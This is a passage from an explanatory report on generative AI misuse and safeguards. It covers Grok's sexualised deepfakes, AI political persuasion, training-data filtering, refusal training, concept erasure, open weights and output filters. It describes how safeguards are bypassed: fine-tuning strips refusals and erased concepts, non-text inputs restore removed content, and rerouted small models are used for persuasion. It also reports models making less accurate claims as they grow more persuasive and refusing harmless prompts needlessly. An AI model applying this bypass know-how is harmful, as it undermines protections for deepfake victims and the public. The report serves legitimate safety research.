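The counts differ partly because they included different people and used broader or narrower definitions. The center's definition included anyone in swimwear or underwear. Both counts include pictures regardless of consent, so some of the pictures harmed nobody, such as those that people requested of themselves. Even the lower figure is very large. Conger and colleagues compare it with Mr. Deepfakes, once one of the largest forums for sexual fakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

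The estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 pictures in the sample. Even if the center classified every picture correctly, sampling error alone would allow a figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, treats the whole figure as child sexual abuse material, but not every picture the center would class as sexualised meets a legal definition of abuse. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

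Photo editing made these pictures possible, but it doesn't explain why there were so many, since other generators could also edit photographs and nudify apps had existed for years. Grok put the feature next to other people's photographs on a large network and published the results automatically. Its users may also have been a different group from the offenders who trade abuse material. The Internet Watch Foundation found that some dark-web forums advise members against hosted tools such as Grok's, or ban members who use them, because the operator could trace the users. Those offenders prefer to run open-weight models on their own machines.

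### How the company and the authorities responded

On 8 January, X restricted Grok's image creation to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of pictures. The following week, it announced that users could no longer ask Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual pictures in private. In June, *Wired* still found dozens of sexual fakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

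Several countries temporarily banned Grok or opened investigations. The British regulator Ofcom began investigating X on 12 January and could fine it up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. By mid-October, Ofcom had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content and had not reached a provisional finding (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

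British law also limits whom Ofcom can pursue. MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law* (2026) explains that the investigation doesn't include xAI, the company that built the generator, because the Online Safety Act restricts Ofcom's power over illegal images that a standalone chatbot creates. Ofcom is therefore examining how X handled the risk that the pictures would spread.

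The EU's investigation has a similar focus. On 26 January, the European Commission announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that it would examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Vergnolle, still waiting for the outcome on 3 December, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had mentioned Grok and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". An EU ban on nudification systems took effect that week, but Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce the ones it already had.

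In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued X, SpaceX and SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXSI, on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to win users for a lagging product. According to Rankin, SpaceXSI replied that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool and that those people should be prosecuted. The number of images fell sharply within days of X's first restriction, which suggests that the company could have prevented much of the harm by launching the feature with limits.

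### Fakes of politicians

Public figures are easy targets because their portraits are widely available. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) looked for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual fakes and similar material. They describe 50 members as depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 are women, or about one in six of the Parliament's women.

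"Associated with" covers several kinds of findings here. The researchers found manipulated pictures online of eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found pages that showed a biography or portrait beside a link to a nudify app. Other cases were search results that might lead to nothing. An official portrait and a link let each visitor make a new fake, so a site with such pages doesn't need to store one that a victim could have removed.

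### Letters without a writer

Language models similarly make it easier to tailor persuasion to many people. Someone who wanted to deceive or convince strangers by post or email used to have to choose between sending a crude message to a million people and a careful one to a few. A model can write a million careful messages, each using the recipient's name, job or latest message from the prompt. This suits phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or sending money) and political campaigning equally well. Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

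*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 19 language models could change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. Compared with people who had no persuasive conversation, the most effective version of GPT-4o moved opinion by nearly 12 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by 9.

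Tailoring messages to personal data increased persuasion much less than many people had feared. The researchers gave models each person's starting opinion and reasons, and also trained models on such data together with age, gender and political leanings. These methods added 0.43 points on average, and none added more than one point. Conversation made a much bigger difference. A fixed 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved people by about 7 points, and a chat with it was 52 percent more persuasive. A chat lets the model respond to each objection, which may be a more useful kind of tailoring than using a personal profile. It also lets the model present more material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of responding.

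The amount of information a model gives seems to matter most for persuasion. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling models to use stories or appeal to people's moral values worked less well. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate. A model's fluent falsehoods can help someone who only wants to win an argument.

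A campaign doesn't need the largest model either. The researchers had a small Llama model with 8 billion weights generate at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model picked the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as a GPT-4o version from August 2024. The method relies on replies being drawn at random, because a model that always wrote the same reply would leave nothing to choose from. A model of that size can run on a laptop, where a company can't stop someone from using it by banning their account.

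### Against skilled people

The 2026 study compared newer models with human persuaders, many of them experts, in 18,978 text conversations. Competitive debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with a chat about a neutral topic. The AI figure is the average of the first two experiments.

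| Persuader | Shift in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage came from speed and volume. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things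 up.

In the experiment closest to fraud, people talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. A fraudster would want the same skill, and an appeal for a fake charity could use identical text, so harmful uses can be hard to tell from good ones. But giving part of a small bonus to a famous charity is much easier than sending savings to a stranger, so the result doesn't show how many people would fall for a scam.

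### From a conversation to an election

Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could reach again, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a measurable effect on a new donation decision. This fading matters a good deal for a campaign that starts a year before an election, but much less for fraud, where the victim pays the same day.

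A campaign also has to get people to talk to its model. The participants were volunteers in paid surveys, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. If a campaign had such conversations with one voter in fifty, and the effects matched those in the experiment, the shift in average agreement across the electorate would be about a quarter of a point at first and 0.04 points some months later. Changing someone's opinion on an issue may not change their vote, and the other side can use the same tools. A shift of that size could still decide an election with a margin of a few thousand votes, but it is far from mass manipulation.

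Hackenburg and colleagues are cautious for similar reasons. They note that a message's reach usually varies much more than its persuasiveness, and that firm opinions and short attention spans have long limited political persuasion. AI doesn't obviously remove either obstacle. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not help much, though, because earlier research found that it didn't make them less persuasive. A more lasting danger may be that companies decide which positions their models will argue for, which would give the companies influence even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

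### Explaining how something works

A model that has learned from chemistry textbooks and security manuals can explain what is in them. Unlike a book, it can also answer follow-up questions, put a technical passage into plain words or suggest why an attempt failed. These abilities help students and laboratory staff, and they could also help someone planning an attack. The added danger depends on how much more the model helps that person than a library or search engine would. It also depends on whether the answers are right, since a beginner who needs the help would struggle to notice a wrong step.

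Images can also give this kind of help. In 2025 OpenAI warned that its GPT-4o image generator could, without safety controls, provide diagrams and instructions for making weapons. A picture can contain a page of writing, which a program that checks only the text of a chat would miss.

For Images 2.5, OpenAI therefore tested whether its image models could answer questions about biology and computer attacks. It took tests designed for language models, had the image models draw their working and final answer as a picture, and graded only the answer. Neither of the two models reached "High", OpenAI's threshold for capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm. The tests didn't measure what a chatbot's language model can explain. OpenAI still handles biological requests to Images 2.5 as if the models had reached that threshold, and checks the pictures users upload and receive. Because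 a single question about a microbe rarely reveals what someone intends, it also looks for patterns across conversations and suspends some accounts for repeated misuse.

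## What can be built into the model itself, and does it last when the weights are public?

Developers can limit a model by leaving material out of its training data, by training it to refuse, or by editing its weights after training so that it no longer produces a certain concept. All three methods affect the weights themselves, so every copy of the model includes their effects. But anyone with a copy can change the weights, and some of these limits withstand that much better than others.

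### Leaving material out of the training data

Web collections for training contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for people to read, so developers rely on classifiers that estimate whether a text deals with an unwanted subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a filter for biology that could be relevant to weapons. Its first stage checked each document for terms drawn from about 24,000 scientific papers. About 92 percent of documents passed. A small language model trained on labelled examples could then examine the rest, so that ordinary articles mentioning pathogens could be kept. The filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as the training.

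The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on all the data and some on filtered data, and tested them on harmless questions about related biology. A model could score 46 percent on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest of the four answers, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that measured the probability of each answer without showing the model the alternatives. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, while their general knowledge didn't suffer.

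The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after training. O'Brien and colleagues caution that this isn't much computation for a determined attacker. Good training material may be harder to get, since the harmless collection the researchers used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions.

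Removing whole documents is crude because a long article may contain only one dangerous paragraph, and the developer must either lose the article or keep the paragraph. Even short fragments can teach a model something. Rathi and Radford (2026) recount in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some French from brief quotations in English documents. They filtered single tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They left the medical tokens out of the training loss, so the model wasn't trained to predict them but still learned from the rest of the document.

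In the study's largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, filtering tokens worked far better than filtering documents. A model trained on unfiltered data needed only about 1/7,000 of the computation to predict medical text as well as the token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match the document-filtered model. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in biology. Filtering became more effective as models grew, but even the largest was tiny by commercial standards.

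Results from a large commercial model are less encouraging. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights, after removing material on cyberattacks from its training. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports results from the company's own test, in which models exploit real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, the released version 81 percent, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3 percent. The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed but undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3.

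Moonshot also removed such material from its reinforcement learning tasks, according to *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA. But the company wanted to keep the model's general programming skill, and understanding a program well makes its flaws easier to find. K3.1 Pro also builds on K3, so it may have kept what K3 had learned.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering training data seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small share of the training documents, so a developer can remove most of their sources. A model needs no such facts to be abusive or to try to comply with a harmful request. In earlier experiments, safety-trained models were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour if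 toxic text had been left out of their original training data.

### What a model can work out or look up

Removing every sentence that states a fact from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model lacks that fact, because the model may be able to infer it from what remains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by training language models on scattered evidence that never stated the conclusion. One model identified an unnamed city as Paris. Others, trained only on the results of individual coin flips, could state whether the coin was biased.

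These conclusions were simple, though, and a laboratory procedure involves many details that a model may not be able to infer from hints. The filtered biology models were trained on plenty of related science and still scored no better than chance on the harder test. Larger models may draw more inferences, so this result may not hold for them.

A more immediate problem is that the prompt can supply the information a filtered model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and let the models read the relevant summary before answering. The filtered models did well because they had kept their general ability to understand scientific text. A model with web search can find such text itself. The researchers note that the user could also search the web, so the model may add little in such cases.

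This limitation can be useful for a hosted model. A company could leave sensitive biology out of the weights and connect the model to a specialist database only for users it trusts. A vaccine researcher would then get full answers from the same model that gives anonymous users little information on the subject.

### Training a model to refuse

Companies also train their models to decline harmful requests. They add such requests, paired with refusals, to the instruction-tuning examples, which makes the tokens of a refusal more probable after similar prompts. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model for refusing them. They also have to reward helpful answers to harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, or the model will start refusing those too.

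Suppose an answer to some harmful request can begin in only two ways. The token that starts the instructions has a score of 3, and the token that starts a refusal has a score of 0. At temperature 1, the model gives the instructions 95 percent of the time. If training raises the refusal's score to 8, the chance of getting the instructions falls to 0.7 percent, or about one attempt in 150. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer would still be about half. More training can make the probability of a harmful answer far smaller, but it cannot make it zero.

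The scores also depend on the whole prompt. Training lowers the probability of a harmful answer most reliably when the request resembles the training examples, and unfamiliar wording may produce quite different scores. The knowledge needed for the answer usually stays in the weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, cites the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps.

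Filtering and refusal training can work together. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions, the token-filtered models learned to do so better than the unfiltered one, although a model that knows no medicine might be expected to have trouble recognising which questions to decline.

Refusal training can also make a model turn down harmless requests. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, measured this in six models in August 2026, using several public collections of prompts. The 5,914 harmless prompts came mostly from collections designed to provoke needless refusals. The models answered nearly everything in the older, well-known collections. Jordan also sent each refused prompt, except the clearly harmful ones, four more times. Depending on the model, 9 to 144 prompts were refused in some of these attempts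 but not others, so the same request can succeed or fail by chance.

Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model. The company's tests of computer security requests in its programming tool showed a clearer trade-off, with Sonnet 5 refusing malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refusing more harmless ones.

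### Removing a concept from an image model

A diffusion model can't write a refusal, so researchers have looked for ways to make it unable to draw certain things, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. *VisualErase* (2026) explains that it is still difficult to filter web-scale picture collections thoroughly. Concept removal, or concept erasure, instead changes a model after its main training, with the aim of leaving everything else intact.

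One method of removing a concept from a model reverses guidance, the technique that exaggerates a prompt's effect. Suppose a developer wants to remove newspapers. For one value in a noisy picture, the original network predicts noise of 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 with the word "newspaper", so the word adds 0.3. The developer fine-tunes the network to subtract 0.3 instead, which makes its new target for "newspaper" −0.1. After many adjustments like this, a request for a fox reading a newspaper should produce a fox holding something else or nothing. Other methods edit the cross-attention layers, through which a prompt's words influence the picture.

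Removing a concept more completely can damage the rest of the model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) compares several methods on an early version of Stable Diffusion. The paper's own method had a removal rate of 96.8 percent, and a score for how well pictures match their prompts fell only from 25.8 to 24.6. Another method reached 100 percent, but the score fell to 14.1, and the model became much worse at drawing other things. A developer who compared only removal rates would still choose that model.

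A high removal rate in such tests may also apply only to written prompts. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) found that existing removal methods worked well against text prompts but largely failed against other kinds of input, which matter for image editing and personalised generation. With these inputs and full access to the model, testers got the supposedly removed concept to reappear more than 90 percent of the time.

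Shi, Wei and colleagues (*What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, 2026) examined six removal methods and 13 concepts. They first confirmed that the edited models no longer drew the removed concept on request. They then changed some of the network's internal values during generation, without changing the weights or the prompt. Everyday objects and nudity often returned, while most artistic styles and copyrighted characters seldom did.

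The researchers had taken these changes from the original model, so they may have put back information that the removal had deleted. Some of the pictures also contained only textures or parts of the concept. So the results don't prove that the concepts were still stored, but they mean that acceptable pictures aren't enough to show that a concept is gone.

### What changes when the weights are public

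A company that hosts a model can combine all these measures with checks, account suspensions and later corrections. Once the weights are public, each safeguard depends partly on whoever runs the model.

| Safeguard | On the company's computers | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Limits what the model knows | Still limits it, but users can supply or teach the missing material |
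| Refusal training | Makes harmful answers unlikely | Fine-tuning can weaken it |
| Concept removal | Suppresses a concept for many prompts | Fine-tuning can restore the concept |
| Hidden instructions, filters and marks added afterwards | The company controls them | The user can leave them out |
| Account bans and withdrawal | The company can stop a user or everyone | Neither affects existing copies |

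O'Brien and colleagues report that a few hundred steps of further training, or fewer, can consistently undo existing methods for making models resistant to tampering. This can happen without any harmful intent. In their experiments, fine-tuning on unrelated, harmless text quickly undid one protective method, though it didn't restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone changes them. British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive computer operations, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The evaluators had switched off the outer safeguards of the closed American models they used for comparison, but the companies that make those models keep these safeguards on for the public.

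### Models made to depict one person

Fine-tuning can also give a model a new ability, such as drawing a particular person. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Users downloaded these models almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. About 80 percent of the models were small add-ons that adapt a general open-weight generator. Users uploaded almost 2,400 in December 2024 alone.

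Of about 2,000 models examined more closely on Civitai and another site, Hugging Face, 96 percent depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. One of the supposed celebrities had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The uploads came from a fairly small group of 2,804 users, one of whom uploaded 975 models.

Hawkins and colleagues didn't generate any pictures, for ethical reasons, so they inferred the models' purposes from their names, labels and descriptions. About 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models had the label "sexy", but only 0.2 percent had the label "nude". These figures don't show how many people used the models for sexual pictures. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to hide that purpose, and the site can't see what people generate on their own computers.

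In May 2025 Civitai banned models of real people, citing pressure from payment companies and new laws, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported. Users had already begun saving copies. They then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The ban made the models harder to find on Civitai, their main site, but couldn't remove them from the computers of people who had downloaded them.

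In a later count covering many more types of model, Wang, Xu and Lin (*Monet*, 2026) searched eight sites and found 23,947 image models advertised for purposes that major sites prohibit or restrict. About 12 percent were still available elsewhere after their original site had banned them. Most were for sexual content, some of which is legal, and only 935 were for depicting real people. The search relied on 99 keywords, so this lower number doesn't show how well Civitai's ban worked.

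Removing every person-specific model still wouldn't protect most victims on one anonymous forum. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied the forum for 41 days and identified 24,105 AI-generated sexual images and videos, about 56 percent of which depicted people who weren't celebrities. The shared person-specific models were overwhelmingly of famous women, but a photograph and a general model can be enough to make images of someone unknown. Detection software attributed over 42 percent of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and about two thirds of the videos to another open-weight model.

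### The case for publishing weights

Much of what outsiders know about generative models comes from open weights. Researchers used the weights to compute the probability of every token, which they needed to measure how much of *Harry Potter* a model had stored. Shi's team needed the network's internal values to discover that a model that seemed to have lost a removed concept could still draw it. Few universities could afford to train a leading model, so without published weights they would have to take developers' word for many of their claims. O'Brien and colleagues published the weights of their own models so that others could study how filtering affects them.

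Open weights also make users less dependent on a few companies. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model that a large company has no commercial reason to improve for them. The owner of a hosted model can raise its price, change its rules or shut it down. The owner can also decide which political positions the model will write arguments for. Users who can choose and modify a model are less exposed to that political influence. Hosting doesn't guarantee responsible control, as xAI's late restrictions on Grok showed.

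According to InternetUA, Moonshot argues that open weights help security because more organisations can check their own software. The same ability can help attackers, so the benefit depends partly on whether defenders repair flaws before attackers use them. Moonshot also says it wants to avoid releasing open weights that extend what is possible in cyberattacks. By its own count, an open-weight model from its rival DeepSeek had already scored 85.7 percent on the hacking test, so K3.1 Pro's 81 percent may have given attackers little they didn't already have. This is a reasonable way to judge a single release, but if every developer judges its releases against the best available model, one careless release makes later ones easier to justify.

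The case for open weights is much weaker for models of particular people made without their consent. Researchers don't need these add-ons to examine a general model, and hospitals don't need them to keep records private. Hawkins and colleagues propose that sites require evidence of consent before hosting a model of a real person, which would leave general open-weight models available.

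## How do filters and monitors work during use, and how much do they stop?

A company that hosts a model can check every request and result during use. Filters do most of this checking. They examine a prompt or an output and block it if necessary. Monitors check a model's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, throughout a longer task, and can raise an alarm or stop the model.

### Scores and thresholds

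Most filters are classifiers, which learn from examples labelled harmful or harmless and then compute a score, say between 0 and 1, for each new item. The company chooses a threshold, and the filter blocks everything that scores above it. OpenAI offers developers a free filter that accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category of harm, plus one overall flag, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Developers can follow the flags or use the scores to set their own thresholds, so a drawing app for children can block mild violence that a site for war reporting lets through.

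The scores of harmful and harmless items overlap, so every threshold leads to mistakes. A film still full of fake blood may score higher than a dim photograph of a real killing. Suppose a company tests its filter on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless pictures and gets these invented results:

| Threshold | Harmful pictures caught | Harmful pictures missed | Harmless pictures blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
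| 0.3 | 980 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 800 | 200 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.3 catches 180 more harmful pictures but also blocks 58 more harmless ones. The company needs a better classifier to reduce both kinds of mistake at once. A filter's recall is the share of harmful items it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall.

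### The layers around ChatGPT Images 2.5

When someone asks ChatGPT for a fox reading a newspaper, a language model first compares the request with OpenAI's policy and can refuse it before the image generator starts. A second model, which handles both text and pictures, then checks everything the generator is about to receive, and checks the finished picture before the user gets it. OpenAI calls this model a safety reasoning model and trained it to consider the intent behind a prompt as well as the rules.

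Checking text and pictures together is important for image editing. "Put him in handcuffs" is harmless when the uploaded picture shows a cartoon fox but may not be when it shows the user's neighbour. A filter that checks the instruction and the picture separately could approve both.

The prompt can also contain evidence of misuse that the finished picture lacks. A fake photograph of a flooded street looks harmless unless the checker knows that the user asked for proof of a disaster that never happened.

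In the last layer, automated systems and human reviewers check accounts for biological misuse after the user receives the output. This review also uses the image checker's findings.

### How many forbidden pictures got through

OpenAI tested this system on prompts it had written to produce forbidden pictures. Each attempt could end in a safe picture, a block, or a forbidden picture that the filters failed to stop. The filters failed to stop a forbidden picture in 1.09 percent of all attempts with GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, 1.41 percent with its sister model Flare, and 1.64 percent with the older Images 2.0.

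These differences may be due to chance. OpenAI compared the systems with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts on which two systems had different outcomes. If the two systems are equally good, each should do better on about half of these prompts. For forbidden pictures, the difference from an even split was not statistically significant, overall or in any category.

The results for Sunburst varied a good deal by category:

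| Category | Safe picture | Blocked | Forbidden picture got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

The system stopped sexual content mostly by blocking it, while in the other categories it usually returned a safe picture. A faulty filter would therefore probably cause the most harm with sexual requests.

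OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts, but the percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193, of which one got through with Sunburst, two with Flare and four with Images 2.0. The percentages for extremism fit a set of only 39, of which none got through with Sunburst. A system that let through 5 percent of such prompts would have about a 14 percent chance of blocking all 39, so this result is weak evidence that Sunburst blocks them reliably.

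The test also can't show how often ChatGPT's pictures break the rules in ordinary use, because OpenAI chose difficult prompts on purpose. The prompts were fixed, so the test doesn't represent people who rephrase a request after each failure. A program labelled the pictures and may have made mistakes. OpenAI reported no false-positive rate, so nobody can judge how many harmless requests the same settings block. The figures date from September, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a separate system card for Images 2.6.

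### What each layer adds

An earlier test measured the layers separately. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from difficult prompts and had an automated grader judge each one ten times. By consensus of those judgments, 685 pictures broke the rules. The image check detected 87.3 percent of these and the prompt check 77.2 percent. Together they detected 96.1 percent and missed 27 pictures.

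If the two checks made unrelated mistakes, about 20 pictures would have gotten past both. The actual number was somewhat higher, which suggests that some pictures are hard for both checks. Adding a second check therefore helps less than multiplying the miss rates would predict.

The thinking mode of Images 2.0 produced forbidden pictures in 6.7 percent of attempts, compared with 22 percent in standard mode, because OpenAI had trained it to turn forbidden requests into acceptable ones. The checks caught 87.5 percent of the forbidden pictures that remained, a lower rate than in standard mode, perhaps because the obvious cases were already gone. A lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean a less safe product, since undetected forbidden pictures resulted from 0.8 percent of attempts in thinking mode and 0.9 percent in standard mode. The September test gave 1.64 percent for Images 2.0, so percentages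 from different tests aren't directly comparable.

Some reported results are much vaguer. A bioweapons expert examined pictures from Images 2.0 and found a few accurate enough that they might help a novice with harmful tasks. OpenAI then tested its checker on 772 pictures in this risk category, but reported only that the results were comparable to those of its text filters.

Outsiders also know little about the classifiers that look for new child abuse imagery. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that there are fewer than five commercial products, and that Thorn and Google make most of the outside classifiers that platforms disclose. Possessing the material needed to test them is illegal, and the makers have little incentive to publish rigorous analyses in such a small market. OpenAI now lists a card for its own abuse-image classifier among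 its safety documents.

### Rare harm among billions of requests

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even a very accurate filter blocks will be harmless. In an invented example, people make 4 billion requests, one in 100,000 of them harmful, and the filter misses 1 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It would then block 39,600 harmful requests and about 4 million harmless ones, so about 99 percent of the blocked requests would be harmless.

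| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 40,000 | 3,999,960,000 |
| Blocked | 39,600 | about 4 million |
| Let through | 400 | about 3,996 million |

The filter stops 99 percent of harmful pictures, but only about one in a hundred of its blocks is correct. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be a hundred times lower, about 0.001 percent. A test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless pictures would hide this problem, because 99.9 percent of the filter's blocks in that test would be correct.

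A second, more careful check of the blocked requests can release most of the harmless ones. If it keeps blocking 1 percent of the harmless requests and lets through 1 percent of the harmful ones, the number of harmless requests blocked falls from 4 million to about 40,000, but the total number of harmful requests let through roughly doubles, to 796. The second check examines only one request in a thousand, so the company can afford to use a much more expensive model for it.

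When companies review accounts, they treat repeated flags as further evidence of misuse. If a filter wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless requests, a user who makes 100 such requests has almost a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm but less than a one in 6,000 chance of three or more. These figures assume that the errors are unrelated, but a doctor who regularly asks for pictures of wounds may trigger the same error repeatedly. A company that suspends accounts automatically would therefore suspend some people because of their profession.

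### Checking unfinished results

An autoregressive language model never changes a token it has already produced, so a filter can check the first sentence of an answer while the model is writing the second. If the filter finds something harmful, the program stops the model before it writes the rest. The user may already have read the beginning, though, unless the product holds back each passage until the filter has approved it.

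Diffusion language models offer less opportunity to check text while it is being generated. DiffusionGemma can revise any of the 256 tokens in a block until the block is finished, so an early check might flag words that won't be in the final text.

Image diffusion raises the same difficulty, since every part of the picture can change until the last step. But the program estimates the finished picture at each step, and a filter could examine that estimate. If the generator works on a compressed picture, the program would have to run the decoder first. Early estimates are blurred, so halfway through, a filter might recognise the outline of a naked body but probably couldn't identify the face or read the headline on the fox's newspaper. A classifier trained only on finished pictures might also do badly on blurred ones.

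Such an early check has little benefit. The user normally receives nothing until the picture is finished, so a final check can prevent the same harm with better evidence. Stopping halfway saves half the computation, but only for the pictures that the filter blocks. An autoregressive image model is closer to a language model. If the model draws from top to bottom, a filter could examine the completed top half, though it couldn't determine what the bottom half will contain.

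### Anthropic's filters for text

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a family of text filters that Anthropic trains from written rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules describe harmful and permitted content, and Anthropic uses them to generate artificial training examples. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones. The first version used one classifier to check the prompt and another to check the answer as the model wrote it. It increased computation by 23 percent and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic.

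*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which checks each part of the answer together with the prompt because some harmful exchanges look innocent when a filter examines the two separately. This version of the filter needed 50% more computation because a larger model now had to check the answers.

The researchers made up for that cost by using two stages. A small classifier checked every exchange and passed about 10 percent to a larger one, which decided whether to refuse. Because the first stage didn't refuse anything, its threshold could be set low enough to catch nearly all attacks, even though this caused many false alarms. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the single large classifier. In the final version, the first stage doesn't need a separate model.

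### Using the model's own activations

While a language model processes text, its layers compute long lists of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a very small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. It multiplies each activation *a* by a learned weight *w* and adds the results to a constant *b*:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

Suppose there are only three activations, 0.5, 2 and −1, with weights of 1, 1.5 and −0.5, and the constant is −3. The score is 0.5 + 3 + 0.5 − 3 = 1. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢᶜᵒʳᵉ), converts this to a probability of 0.73 that the exchange is harmful.

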